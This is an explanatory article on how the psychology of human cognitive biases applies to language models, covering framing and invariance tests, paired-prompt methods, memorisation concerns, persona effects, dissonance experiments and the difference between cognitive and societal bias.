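# Human cognitive biases as a lens on decisions made by language models

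## What a cognitive bias is, and how a language model comes to choose

Cognitive biases are predictable errors in judgement and choice, and psychologists have been cataloguing them in people since the early 1970s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often make errors that look similar. In a well-known example, an outbreak threatens 600 people and there are two possible responses. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves no one. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave this choice to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They also gave it the same choice described in terms of deaths, so that the sure option read "400 people will die for certain". The outcomes are the same in both versions. They repeated the test with scenarios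 about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Across the four scenarios, GPT-4.1 took the sure option in all 120 runs when the wording described what would be kept, but in only 38% of 120 runs when it described what would be lost.

People tend to switch in the same direction, so researchers use the vocabulary of human bias to describe the model. How well that vocabulary fits is less clear. A model might match people on one bias, exaggerate another and lack a third, and the cause might be the text it learned from or its later training. When a model helps decide who gets a loan or a university place, an answer that depends on wording is unfair to somebody, and the model's explanation may omit the effect of the wording. It is also unclear whether anyone can remove these patterns, and whether all of them should be removed.

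### Errors, and the standards that make them errors

The modern idea of a cognitive bias comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974). They argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. They compared this to how people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. That rule mostly works, because distant objects do look blurrier, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days. Tversky and Kahneman thought the heuristics were "quite useful" in general, a view other psychologists have defended much more strongly, but that they sometimes produce "severe and systematic errors". They did not attribute these errors to wishful thinking or lack of effort, since several persisted when the experimenters rewarded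 correct answers.

A cognitive bias is a systematic deviation of judgement or choice from a stated standard of good reasoning, caused by how the problem is presented or how the judge works through it. (Societal bias, the unequal treatment of people because of the group they belong to, is different.) A pattern in the answers counts as a bias only once someone has named the standard. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) explains why the standard has to come from argument and not from watching what people do. If observed behaviour set the standard, whatever people did would be rational and nobody would need help. For the same reason, neither a model's own behaviour nor typical human answers can be the standard for models; a model that copies the majority of human subjects on the outbreak problem, for example, is just as inconsistent as they are.

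Some philosophers doubt that a systematic departure from a standard is enough to count as a bias. Thomas Kelly defends roughly that account in his recent book *Bias*, and the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* presses a counterexample that Kelly himself raises: a person who makes the same mistake in every long division departs systematically from the rules of arithmetic, yet hardly anyone would call that person biased. This seems right about ordinary English, but psychologists use the word more widely and count some plain errors of logic as biases. The label matters little for the experiments on models, provided the experimenters name the rule that the answers broke and measure how far the answers departed from it.

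Researchers identify most biases by comparing judgments with one of three rules, or normative standards. The usual standard for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which gives how far evidence should move a probability. The odds after seeing the evidence should equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times better the evidence fits one hypothesis than the other. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a personality sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Suppose the sketch fits engineers L times as well as lawyers. The odds that it describes an engineer should be (70/30) × L for the first group and (30/70) × L for the second. The first group's odds should therefore be (7/3)², or about 5.4, times the second's, whatever the value of L. But the two groups gave nearly identical probabilities that the sketch described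 an engineer.

The standard for choices under risk is expected utility. The chooser multiplies how good each outcome is by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Since the chooser decides how good an outcome is, a single choice seldom breaks this rule. A cautious person may reasonably prefer a sure $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $250 on average. A combination of choices can be more clearly wrong. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people that choice together with one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Nearly three quarters took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those picks amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down amount to a 25% chance of winning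 $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The rejected pair has the same odds with a larger gain and a smaller loss, so choosing the other pair is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less.

Invariance, the simplest of the standards, requires that the same case get the same answer however somebody describes it. Tversky and Kahneman describe it as accepted by all theorists. In the outbreak problem, a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average, exactly what the sure option saves, so expected lives don't favor either option and either choice is defensible. But taking the sure option under one description and the gamble under the other violates invariance, because both descriptions are of the same case.

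Invariance is convenient to test because nobody has to know the right answer. Its weakness as a test is the assumption that both descriptions are of the same case. Chandramouli and Gernand concede that the two versions of their outbreak problem may not read as exact complements, since one mentions only the people saved and the other states outright that 400 will die. The difficulty is greater in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 82 models on two versions of a voting problem. The models chose one option in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other. The paper treats the versions as logically equivalent, but one stressed the risk to the individual and the other stressed cooperation. Because the result depends on how many others join in, a reasonable reader might take that emphasis as a clue to what the others will do.

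### Bias and noise

A bias is a systematic error, not an occasional wrong answer. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference between bias and noise with a shooting range. A team with a bent gunsight shows bias because its shots land close together but off target, say low and to the left, so one can predict where the next will land. A team of poor shots shows noise because its shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is hidden, the scatter is visible but the bias is not. Testing for invariance can still reveal bias. If two wordings of the same case produce tight clusters in different places, at least one cluster must be off target, wherever the bull's-eye is.

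Both kinds of error appear in a test from *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024). GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, picked the better of two texts, then picked again with their order swapped. If it chose the same position both times, it contradicted itself, because a different text was now in that position. GPT-3.5 chose the first text both times in 20% of pairs and the second both times in about 4%, so it contradicted itself in about 24% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50%, split evenly between the two positions. Most of GPT-3.5's contradictions favored the first text, which noise alone would not explain. This is a position effect, a preference for an option because of its place in the list.

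### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first set the function's internal numbers through pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and the numbers are adjusted to make the actual next token more probable. After this stage, the model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the outbreak problem, it might well continue with a textbook discussion of it.

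Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning) and on people's judgements of which answer is better (learning from human feedback). They also train many recent models on problems with checkable answers, mainly mathematics, and these models write out their working before they answer. This last kind of training seems to affect choices a good deal. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on simple gambles and found that gain or loss wording hardly changed the choices of reasoning models but strongly changed those of conversational models. GPT-4.1 belongs to the conversational group.

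The model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while someone uses it, but the prompt varies. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including standing instructions from the company that deploys it, the user's question, and any accompanying documents. If two prompts produce different probabilities, something in their text caused the difference.

In the last step, sampling, the software draws one word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Suppose the answer must be A or B, and the model's raw scores for them are a and b. The probability of A is then e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)). If A scores one point higher than B, the model answers A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% of the time at 0.5, and practically always as the temperature nears zero. A model that always gives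 the same answer may therefore have scored it only slightly higher than the alternative.

The lean can also shift a long way without changing the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities over a list of options instead of text and selects the most likely one. Changing a classic framing problem from gain to loss wording raised the probability on the risky option by 34 percentage points on average. Jev still selected the safe option in 97% of runs, down from 100%, so recording only its selections would have missed almost all of the shift. In an edited version of the problem, the same change of wording lowered the probability on the risky option by about 11 points.

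### The paired-prompt test

Human subjects can remember their earlier answers. Somebody who has just chosen to save 200 lives will probably see the connection when the 400 deaths come up, and will try to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the source of the outbreak problem, therefore gave the second wording to a second group. Their result compares groups and doesn't show how any one respondent would have answered the other version. Using a single group can make it hard to separate the effect of wording from other effects. Chandramouli and Gernand also had 198 students work through their four scenarios, always with the two gain-worded ones first and with each topic in one wording only. Among decisions that the students made after reading little or no extra information, the sure option was 19 points less popular in the loss-worded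 scenarios. The two researchers acknowledge that topic, order or fatigue could account for some of that difference.

In a paired-prompt test, an experimenter gives a model the same case with and without a suspected trigger for a bias, then measures the difference in its answers. The experimenter can ask each version hundreds of times because a model can start each conversation with no trace of the last one.

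In an invented example, a university asks a model whether to admit an applicant. One version of the file says the applicant "passed 18 of 20 courses", and the other says the applicant "failed 2 of 20 courses". Everything else is identical. The tester runs each version 100 times, in a new conversation each time. The model admits the applicant in 71 runs of the first version and 54 runs of the second, a difference of 17 percentage points. Sampling alone would produce some difference, so the tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 4 to about 30 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. With 1,000 runs per version and the same admission rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 13 to 21 points. The test establishes that the model breaks invariance, but not whether the applicant deserves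 a place.

More runs make the estimate more precise only for these two prompts in this one model, and a hundred runs are not equivalent to a hundred human participants. Chandramouli and Gernand tried two paraphrases of each of their original scenarios, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. The framing gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

Comparing rates can also miss changes that cancel out. If the word "failed" causes ten applicants to be rejected and ten others to be admitted, the admission rate stays the same even though twenty decisions have changed. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, therefore counted changes case by case. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for advice on 240 high-stakes decisions, and stated the same chance either as the probability of success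 or as the probability of not succeeding. The advice, which could be yes, no or uncertain, changed in 32.4% of matched cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. To check whether this was random variation, they reran part of the test several times on three of the models. Answers differed considerably more often between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording.

Since 2022, researchers have been giving language models tests that psychologists wrote for people. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) reviews this work, beginning with Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who found three of six human biases in OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 also did well on some famous puzzles but much worse when they were slightly edited, which suggests that its training text included the originals. Careful testers therefore now rewrite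 classic problems before using them.

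## What it means for a model to resemble a biased person

A model functionally resembles a biased person when the things that sway people's answers also sway its answers. This definition compares only inputs and outputs, so the process that produces the answers may or may not be similar. The phrase "functionally resembling" appears in a study of admissions decisions, which the section on fairness covers. Almost any error that models and people share would fit this definition, so it helps to distinguish degrees of resemblance.

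### Four grades of resemblance

When people and a model take the same paired-prompt test, the model can resemble people in four grades. In the lowest grade, the trigger moves the model's answers in the same direction as people's, and by more than chance would. If a question has one right answer and several wrong ones, the model has to favor the wrong answer that people favor. In the second grade, the effect is similar in size, within a margin that the tester sets in advance. In the third, the effect has the same moderators, which are the conditions that make it stronger or weaker. If a bias shrinks when people get a clearer version of the problem, it should shrink in the model too. In the fourth, the mechanism is the same, so the same kind of inner process produces the error in both.

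Each grade of resemblance needs its own test, because a model can pass one and fail another. GPT-4.1 showed a framing effect in the same direction as the students in Chandramouli and Gernand's study, but its framing gap was 62 percentage points and theirs was 19.

When a model seems more biased than people, part of the difference may come from its temperature setting. At a temperature near zero, a small shift in the model's probabilities can reverse all of its choices. People in a group differ, so they rarely all reverse their choices together.

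### Why matching answers leave the process open

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies these levels to computer models. The computational level covers what output the system gives for each input, and for what purpose. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses to produce that output. The implementation level covers the physical system that carries out those steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a sorting task, which could be carried out by a laptop running Python or a person with a stack of index cards. Direction, size and moderators belong to the computational level, and mechanism belongs to the algorithmic level.

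Different algorithms can give the same answers, including the same errors. For example, more than one algorithm can produce anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. Suppose the evidence alone supports an estimate of 60, but the question mentions the number 100 and the answer comes out at 70. One algorithm starts at 100, halves the remaining distance to 60 twice, reaching 80 and then 70, and then stops. Another directly computes a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on 60 and one quarter on 100.

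The match is exact in general. If each step leaves a fraction r of the distance between the anchor a and the evidence-based estimate x, then n steps give the answer x + rⁿ(a − x), and so does a weighted average that puts a weight of rⁿ on the anchor. The same moderator can also affect both processes. An instruction to take more care might add a third step to the first process and halve the anchor's weight in the second. Both would then give 65, so nobody could tell from these answers which process produced them.

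Shared moderators are still some evidence about mechanism, because each one rules out a few possible mechanisms. If extra time made no difference to the pull, the step-by-step process would look less likely. More direct evidence has to come from inside the model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers can now study trained models at the level of representations and algorithms, and the section on where the patterns come from covers their findings. The question of mechanism may not always have a clear answer, though, because the line between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

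### The same role or the same purpose

The word "functional" is ambiguous. It can mean that two things play the same input-output role, or that they serve the same purpose. Functional resemblance is a claim about role only. (Philosophers of mind add to the confusion: "computational functionalism" concerns inner processing, which is Marr's algorithmic level and not the one he called computational.)

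The difference matters because some human biases may have a purpose. According to the resource-rational account of anchoring, developed by the psychologist Falk Lieder and colleagues, people stop adjusting because thinking takes time and effort. In the example above, the first step away from the anchor removes 20 points of error, the second removes 10 and the third would remove 5. If the effort of a step is as bad as 6 points of error, the sensible policy is to take two steps and stop at 70. The estimate is still biased, but the policy may be the best available to someone with limited time. The account predicts that the anchor's pull will be stronger when time is scarce and weaker when mistakes have worse consequences.

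It is hard to see how this could apply to a model that answers at once. Such a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is, and cannot stop early to save effort, so an anchored answer takes as much computation as an unanchored one. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* draws a similar contrast for GPT models, which do not have human processing constraints and seem to trade uncertainty against long deliberation differently than people do.

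Reasoning models are a better candidate, since the length of their working can vary. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* mentions research that uses resource-rational analysis to study how many extra tokens a model should generate before it answers. If developers penalised long working during training, a model might learn to stop when the benefit of more tokens no longer outweighed the penalty. Anchoring in that model would serve a purpose similar to the one it serves in people if the anchor's pull weakened as the working grew longer and strengthened when training penalised tokens more heavily. Anchoring alone wouldn't establish that it served this purpose.

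### Lookup tables and memorised experiments

Suppose a table lists survey questions with the share of people who gave each answer, and a program answers each question by picking at random in those proportions. For every question in the table, its answers will show the same biases as people's, in direction and size. But the table has no entry for a changed question, such as a version of the outbreak problem about 540 sick cattle. A claim of functional resemblance therefore has to name the range of cases it covers, and the test has to include new ones. Nobody could build a table with an entry for every possible question, but such a table would pass the test, and should, because the definition doesn't require any particular mechanism.

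A language model might partly be a lookup table. The famous experiments appear in textbooks, papers and blog posts, which are probably in its training data, so it may reproduce the published results without having any general tendency to reason that way. Researchers have raised this memorisation objection since Binz and Schulz (2023) found that small edits to famous puzzles made GPT-3 answer wrongly. They scored each answer on whether it was correct and whether it was human-like. GPT-3 showed some human biases, including the framing effect and an attraction to sure outcomes, but lacked others, including the reversal of risk preferences between gains and losses.

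Researchers usually answer the objection that a model has memorized the test problems by rewriting them. Tang and Kejriwal describe a study by Chen and colleagues that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases, using both standard problems and new ones about operations management, the running of production and supplies. The models behaved consistently across the two sets, which memory of particular problems can't explain. They could still have learned the general pattern from descriptions of human behaviour. That would explain where the bias came from, but the models would still resemble a biased person functionally, because functional resemblance requires a pattern that carries over to new cases.

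*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a newer study, suggests that the objection holds for some effects but not others. It compares a model's behaviour with and without the experiment's name in the prompt, and then on familiar and unfamiliar content. One effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and another appeared either way. A third also needed the name but was stronger on unfamiliar content, the opposite of what simple recall would produce. A single verdict on "human biases in language models" is therefore probably too coarse.

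Telling a model to ignore what it knows is a weaker remedy. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, began each task with an instruction not to use any knowledge of well-known puzzles or psychological tests. The instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and it makes the model's task slightly different from the one people got. Grander and colleagues also rewrote one of their three problems, which makes the result for that problem more informative.

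### Wrong answers that people rarely give

A model can fail a psychologist's test without resembling a person. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to the summary in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024), the smallest models mostly gave odd answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger ones gave the tempting answer, as many people do, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct.

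Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven models of that period, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They gave each model 12 tasks, ten times each, which were nine classic problems and easier versions of three of them. Most wrong answers were not the ones that people typically give, so they did not meet even the lowest grade of resemblance. GPT-3.5 made the human error most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but it made other errors in about 44%. These other errors included bad arithmetic and sound reasoning followed by a final answer that contradicted it.

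The easier versions test a moderator, because they give more context or explanation and people solve them more often. The models generally didn't. On the Wason selection task, which asks which of four cards one must turn over to check a rule, GPT-4 solved the original in nine runs out of ten and the easier version in six. Only a problem about the accuracy of an AIDS test became easier for most of the models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suspect that the originals were in the training text, in which case memory could have hidden a benefit from the easier wording.

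Newer models do much better on this kind of logic, at least in some languages. Grander and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025, along with 169 people, in English, Hebrew and Russian. In their rewritten selection task, an airline agent checks the rule that anyone flying abroad must show a passport. One passenger is flying to London, one is flying to Boston, one shows a passport and one shows an ID card. The agent needs to check the London passenger's document and the ID-card holder's destination. Checking the passport holder can only confirm the rule, and choosing that check is a standard sign of confirmation bias.

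| Correct answers on the passport task | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 of 58 | 17 of 58 | 26 of 53 |
| GPT-4o | 49 of 58 | 51 of 58 | 24 of 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 of 58 | 55 of 58 | 53 of 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 of 58 | 58 of 58 | 53 of 53 |

GPT-4o's success rate was close to people's in Russian (45% versus 49%) but far higher in English (84% versus 19%). People did better in Russian than in English, while GPT-4o did worse. The human groups were volunteers who answered in different languages, so the difference between them may reflect who took part, but nothing here suggests that the same factor influenced both people's and GPT-4o's performance.

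Equal scores are also weak evidence that people and models make the same errors. Another task was to say whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, or whether they are equally common. In English, where "no" is correct, 16 of 58 people and 11 of 58 Claude runs got it right. Grander and colleagues treat Claude's result as human-like because the difference is not statistically significant. But there are two wrong answers, so two groups could score the same while making different mistakes. GPT-4o was right in 2 of 58 English runs but 49 of 58 Hebrew runs, so a result in one language is a poor guide to results in another.

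### Actors and forecasters

An actor who plays a biased juror may judge fairly offstage. A language model's bias can likewise depend on its persona, the description in the prompt of who is supposed to be answering. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that a single sentence describing a persona can remove, weaken or even reverse a bias. It therefore makes more sense to attribute a bias to a model with a particular prompt than to the model in general. Someone subject to a biased decision, however, has no reason to care whether the bias came from a persona.

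However, giving a model a persona doesn't guarantee that it will reason like the person it imitates. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* compared people with GPT-5 playing personas matched to them. Both estimated the probability that Donald Trump would win a given state and the probability that Joe Biden would win it, which should add up to 1. The totals differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

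A model could also predict a bias in people without having it. A psychologist who knows about framing can predict that most people will switch options when the wording changes, and not switch herself. To find out whether a model does the same, a tester has to ask it separately what most people would choose and what it recommends.

Pilli and Nallur (2026) come close to running this test in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. Their 1,648 participants made choices in conversation with a chatbot. Three of the six problems tested framing, including a version of the outbreak problem with 100 people trapped in a tunnel. The other three tested status quo bias, a preference for whichever option is described as the current arrangement. Before the choice, some participants answered simple questions about their tastes, while others had to compare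 several options and remember details. Pilli and Nallur designed the harder conversation to burden working memory, and participants who had it reported more mental effort.

People showed a significant bias in six of the twelve combinations of problem and conversation. The harder conversation strengthened two of the framing effects and left status quo bias about the same. Pilli and Nallur gave seven models each participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice, and had them answer in that person's place. Under a minimal instruction ("You are a participant in a research study"), GPT-4.1 showed bias in all six combinations where people did and in three where they did not, so it matched people in 75% of the combinations. GPT-5 matched in only a third, while a model that never showed bias would have matched in half.

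The models' biases differed greatly in size from people's. Pilli and Nallur measured the sizes with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂ by the formula 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂ and can't exceed about 3.14. In the tunnel problem after the simple conversation, h was 0.21 for people and 1.77 for GPT-4.1. The models ran at temperature zero, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Pilli and Nallur also conclude that the models' predictions reproduced the effect of the harder conversation, but their tables give this little support. They correlated the human and model changes across the six problems for seven models under three instructions, and none of the 21 correlations was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 came closest when the instruction told it to be highly susceptible to biases. Under that instruction, it also showed bias in five of the six combinations where people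 had shown none.

These results don't cleanly separate forecasting from choosing, because the models answered in character and so their predictions were also choices. GPT-4.1 still chose in a biased way when it received only the problem, with no participant to imitate. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the models were probably predicting what a typical person would do rather than what a particular participant would do.

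### Free choice as a test of a moderator

The most disputed test of a moderator concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the essay's position afterwards, which is irrational if they have learned nothing new. The shift is much larger when they believe they chose to write the essay, and it may disappear when somebody ordered them to.

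In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, but it still rated him more favorably after a positive essay than after a negative one. In a second experiment with 900 conversations, some prompts assigned one kind of essay, and others said that GPT-4o could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The ratings after positive and negative essays were 3.2 standard deviations apart when the essay was assigned and 4.2 when GPT-4o was told it could choose.

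Free choice therefore strengthened the effect, as it does in people. Two other findings were less like the human results. The shifts were much larger than any in the human research, although repeated runs of one model may vary less than different people do, which would inflate a measure based on standard deviations. GPT-4o's ratings also moved a long way when it had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a "context window effect", in which positive text makes further positive text more likely. They argue that such an effect shouldn't depend on choice, and take the difference between the two conditions as a sign of a "functional analog" of a human self, without claiming that GPT-4o is conscious. To check whether freely chosen essays were just more persuasive, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and allowing for its ratings hardly changed the result.

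In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment in three ways, sometimes supplying the essay in the user's message instead of having the model write it. The ratings shifted whether or not the model wrote the essay, which is strong evidence that its own act of writing doesn't explain the basic shift. But Cummins and colleagues didn't vary free choice, so their data don't show whether it moderates the shift. On that point they argue only that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt often have large effects, and that the wording about choice may be another example. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had claimed only mimicry of human dissonance, and report new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

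An experiment that varied both the offer of a choice and the source of the essay would be more decisive. If offering a choice strengthened the shift even when the user had supplied the essay, the wording alone would be enough to explain the effect. If it strengthened the shift only for essays that GPT-4o had written, and did so across several paraphrases and topics, the resemblance to people would be much closer, though the mechanism could still be different.

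## How cognitive bias differs from societal bias

In the invented admissions test described earlier, the tester changed "passed 18 of 20 courses" to "failed 2 of 20 courses" and kept the applicant the same. A tester could also keep the wording and change the applicant from a man to a woman, as in a real experiment described in the section on fairness. If the admission rate then changes, the model has a societal bias, meaning that it systematically describes or treats people differently because of their social group.

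*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives an example of each kind of bias. A model trained on text in which mostly male names appear near the word "philosopher" will tend to describe a man when asked for a philosopher, which is a societal bias. A model that prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate has a cognitive bias, because both rates describe the same outcome. The two kinds of bias differ in four ways.

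| | Cognitive bias | Societal bias |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The set-up of the task, such as its wording, its order or a stray number | A cue to somebody's group, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect |
| Who bears the harm | Whoever meets the wrong wording | Members of a known group |
| Which standard it breaks | Sound reasoning, such as Bayes' rule or invariance | Equal treatment |
| How testers detect it | They keep the person and change the presentation | They keep the presentation and change the group |

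People harmed by a societal bias can identify one another by group. For example, women or a regulator can compare women's admission rate with men's. Applicants whose files happened to say "failed" can't make such a comparison, because nobody records which wording a file used. A cognitive bias can deny places to just as many people without producing any gap between groups.

Invariance and equal treatment both require the same answer for the same case, but they differ in what counts as the same case. Invariance applies to two descriptions of one applicant, and hardly anyone disputes it. Equal treatment is a moral and legal rule that applies to a man and a woman with identical files. Its supporters usually want it to hold even when a person's sex carries some statistical information.

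### Errors that belong to both kinds

A stereotype can be a judgement shortcut. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes people's implicit bias as a mental heuristic that allows quick decisions in complex situations. An employer who assumes that a woman will be bad at mathematics, without looking at her grades, shows cognitive bias because she ignores evidence, and societal bias because her error disadvantages women. The two can overlap because cognitive bias concerns how a judgement went wrong, while societal bias concerns whom it treats differently. Either can also occur alone. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects matched a personality sketch to a stereotype of engineers, which was a reasoning error that disadvantaged no social group. A careful calculation from accurate group statistics can treat people unequally without any shortcut.

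A framing effect can also be larger for one group than for another. Suppose a model admits 70% of men and 70% of women when their files contain the phrase "passed 18 of 20 courses", but 65% of men and 50% of women when the phrase is "failed 2 of 20". Changing the applicant's sex makes no difference under the first wording but a 15-point difference under the second. Switching from the first wording to the second lowers the admission rate by 5 points for men and 20 for women. A tester who used only the first wording would call the model fair, so a thorough test has to vary the group and the wording together.

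The closest real result is in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which varied the format of a decision but not its wording. In one format, GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) had to divide two roles between two people from different groups. In the other, it considered one person and answered yes or no. Its decisions were less stereotyped in the second format but still not perfectly even. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from the forced choice. When a model must give each person a different role, it can't approve both for the better one, so a slight preference can decide every case.

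### Direct and indirect questions

Models often answer direct questions about a group without bias but follow the stereotype when the question is indirect. GPT-4 did well on existing fairness tests. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time instead of guessing from a stereotype. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and usually respond faster when the required pairing fits a stereotype. Models don't have comparable reaction times, so the researchers gave them a list of words and had them write one of two group labels next to each.

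The score adds the share of each group's words that fit its stereotype, then subtracts 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and random pairing gives about 0. In one run, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

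Pairing words doesn't disadvantage anyone, so the researchers also tested decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. It tended to recommend Julia for the wedding workshop. Across the eight models, decisions also went against disadvantaged groups on average, though less strongly than the word pairings did. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each additional point on the word score. However, the word list was still in the prompt when GPT-4 decided and could have influenced the decision directly, which weakens the evidence for this link.

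*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same gap between direct and indirect questions in somewhat newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap makes the two kinds of bias harder to tell apart because how the task is set up determines how much the group affects the answer. The unequal treatment is still a societal bias, but a tester who asks only direct questions will miss it.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used a measure closer to reaction time, the number of tokens a model wrote before it sorted a name. They told five reasoning models which pairing to use, such as men with career and women with family, and then reversed the pairing. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 53% more tokens on average when the pairing went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two open models showed the same pattern on most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed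 the opposite pattern on tests of race and gender, perhaps because of its safety training. Its reasoning often mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name.

All five models also wrote more when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The extra reasoning therefore seems to be a general response to unusual pairings, and it matters for fairness only when the pairings are about people and affect how a model treats them. It also may not be much like human hesitation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which deleting half of the written reasoning barely hurt performance, so longer reasoning does not necessarily mean the model found the problem harder.

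### Bayesian hypocrisy

The hardest case is one in which sound reasoning requires unequal treatment. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, point out that if a man and a woman have each performed surgery, the man is statistically more likely to be a doctor. More doctors are men, and performing surgery doesn't prove that somebody is a doctor, because nurses do some minor operations.

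Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor. Suppose also that doctors are five times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If the man has performed surgery, the odds that he is the doctor are (70/30) × 5, which gives a probability of 92%. If the woman has, the odds that she is the doctor are (30/70) × 5, which gives a probability of 68%. Bayes' rule therefore gives different probabilities for two people who did the same thing, because their sexes differ. If nurses never performed surgery, both probabilities would be 100% and sex would no longer matter.

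Cao and colleagues found that 93% of people chose "equally likely" when asked directly whether the man or the woman was more likely to be a doctor. When a fictional Person X said the man was more likely, people rated the statement as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent. But when other participants estimated the probability that the person who had performed surgery was the doctor, their average was 86% for a man and 78% for a woman. In a further study, the same people made this kind of estimate about a pilot and then criticised Person X's statement about doctors. Banaji and her colleagues call this inconsistency Bayesian hypocrisy.

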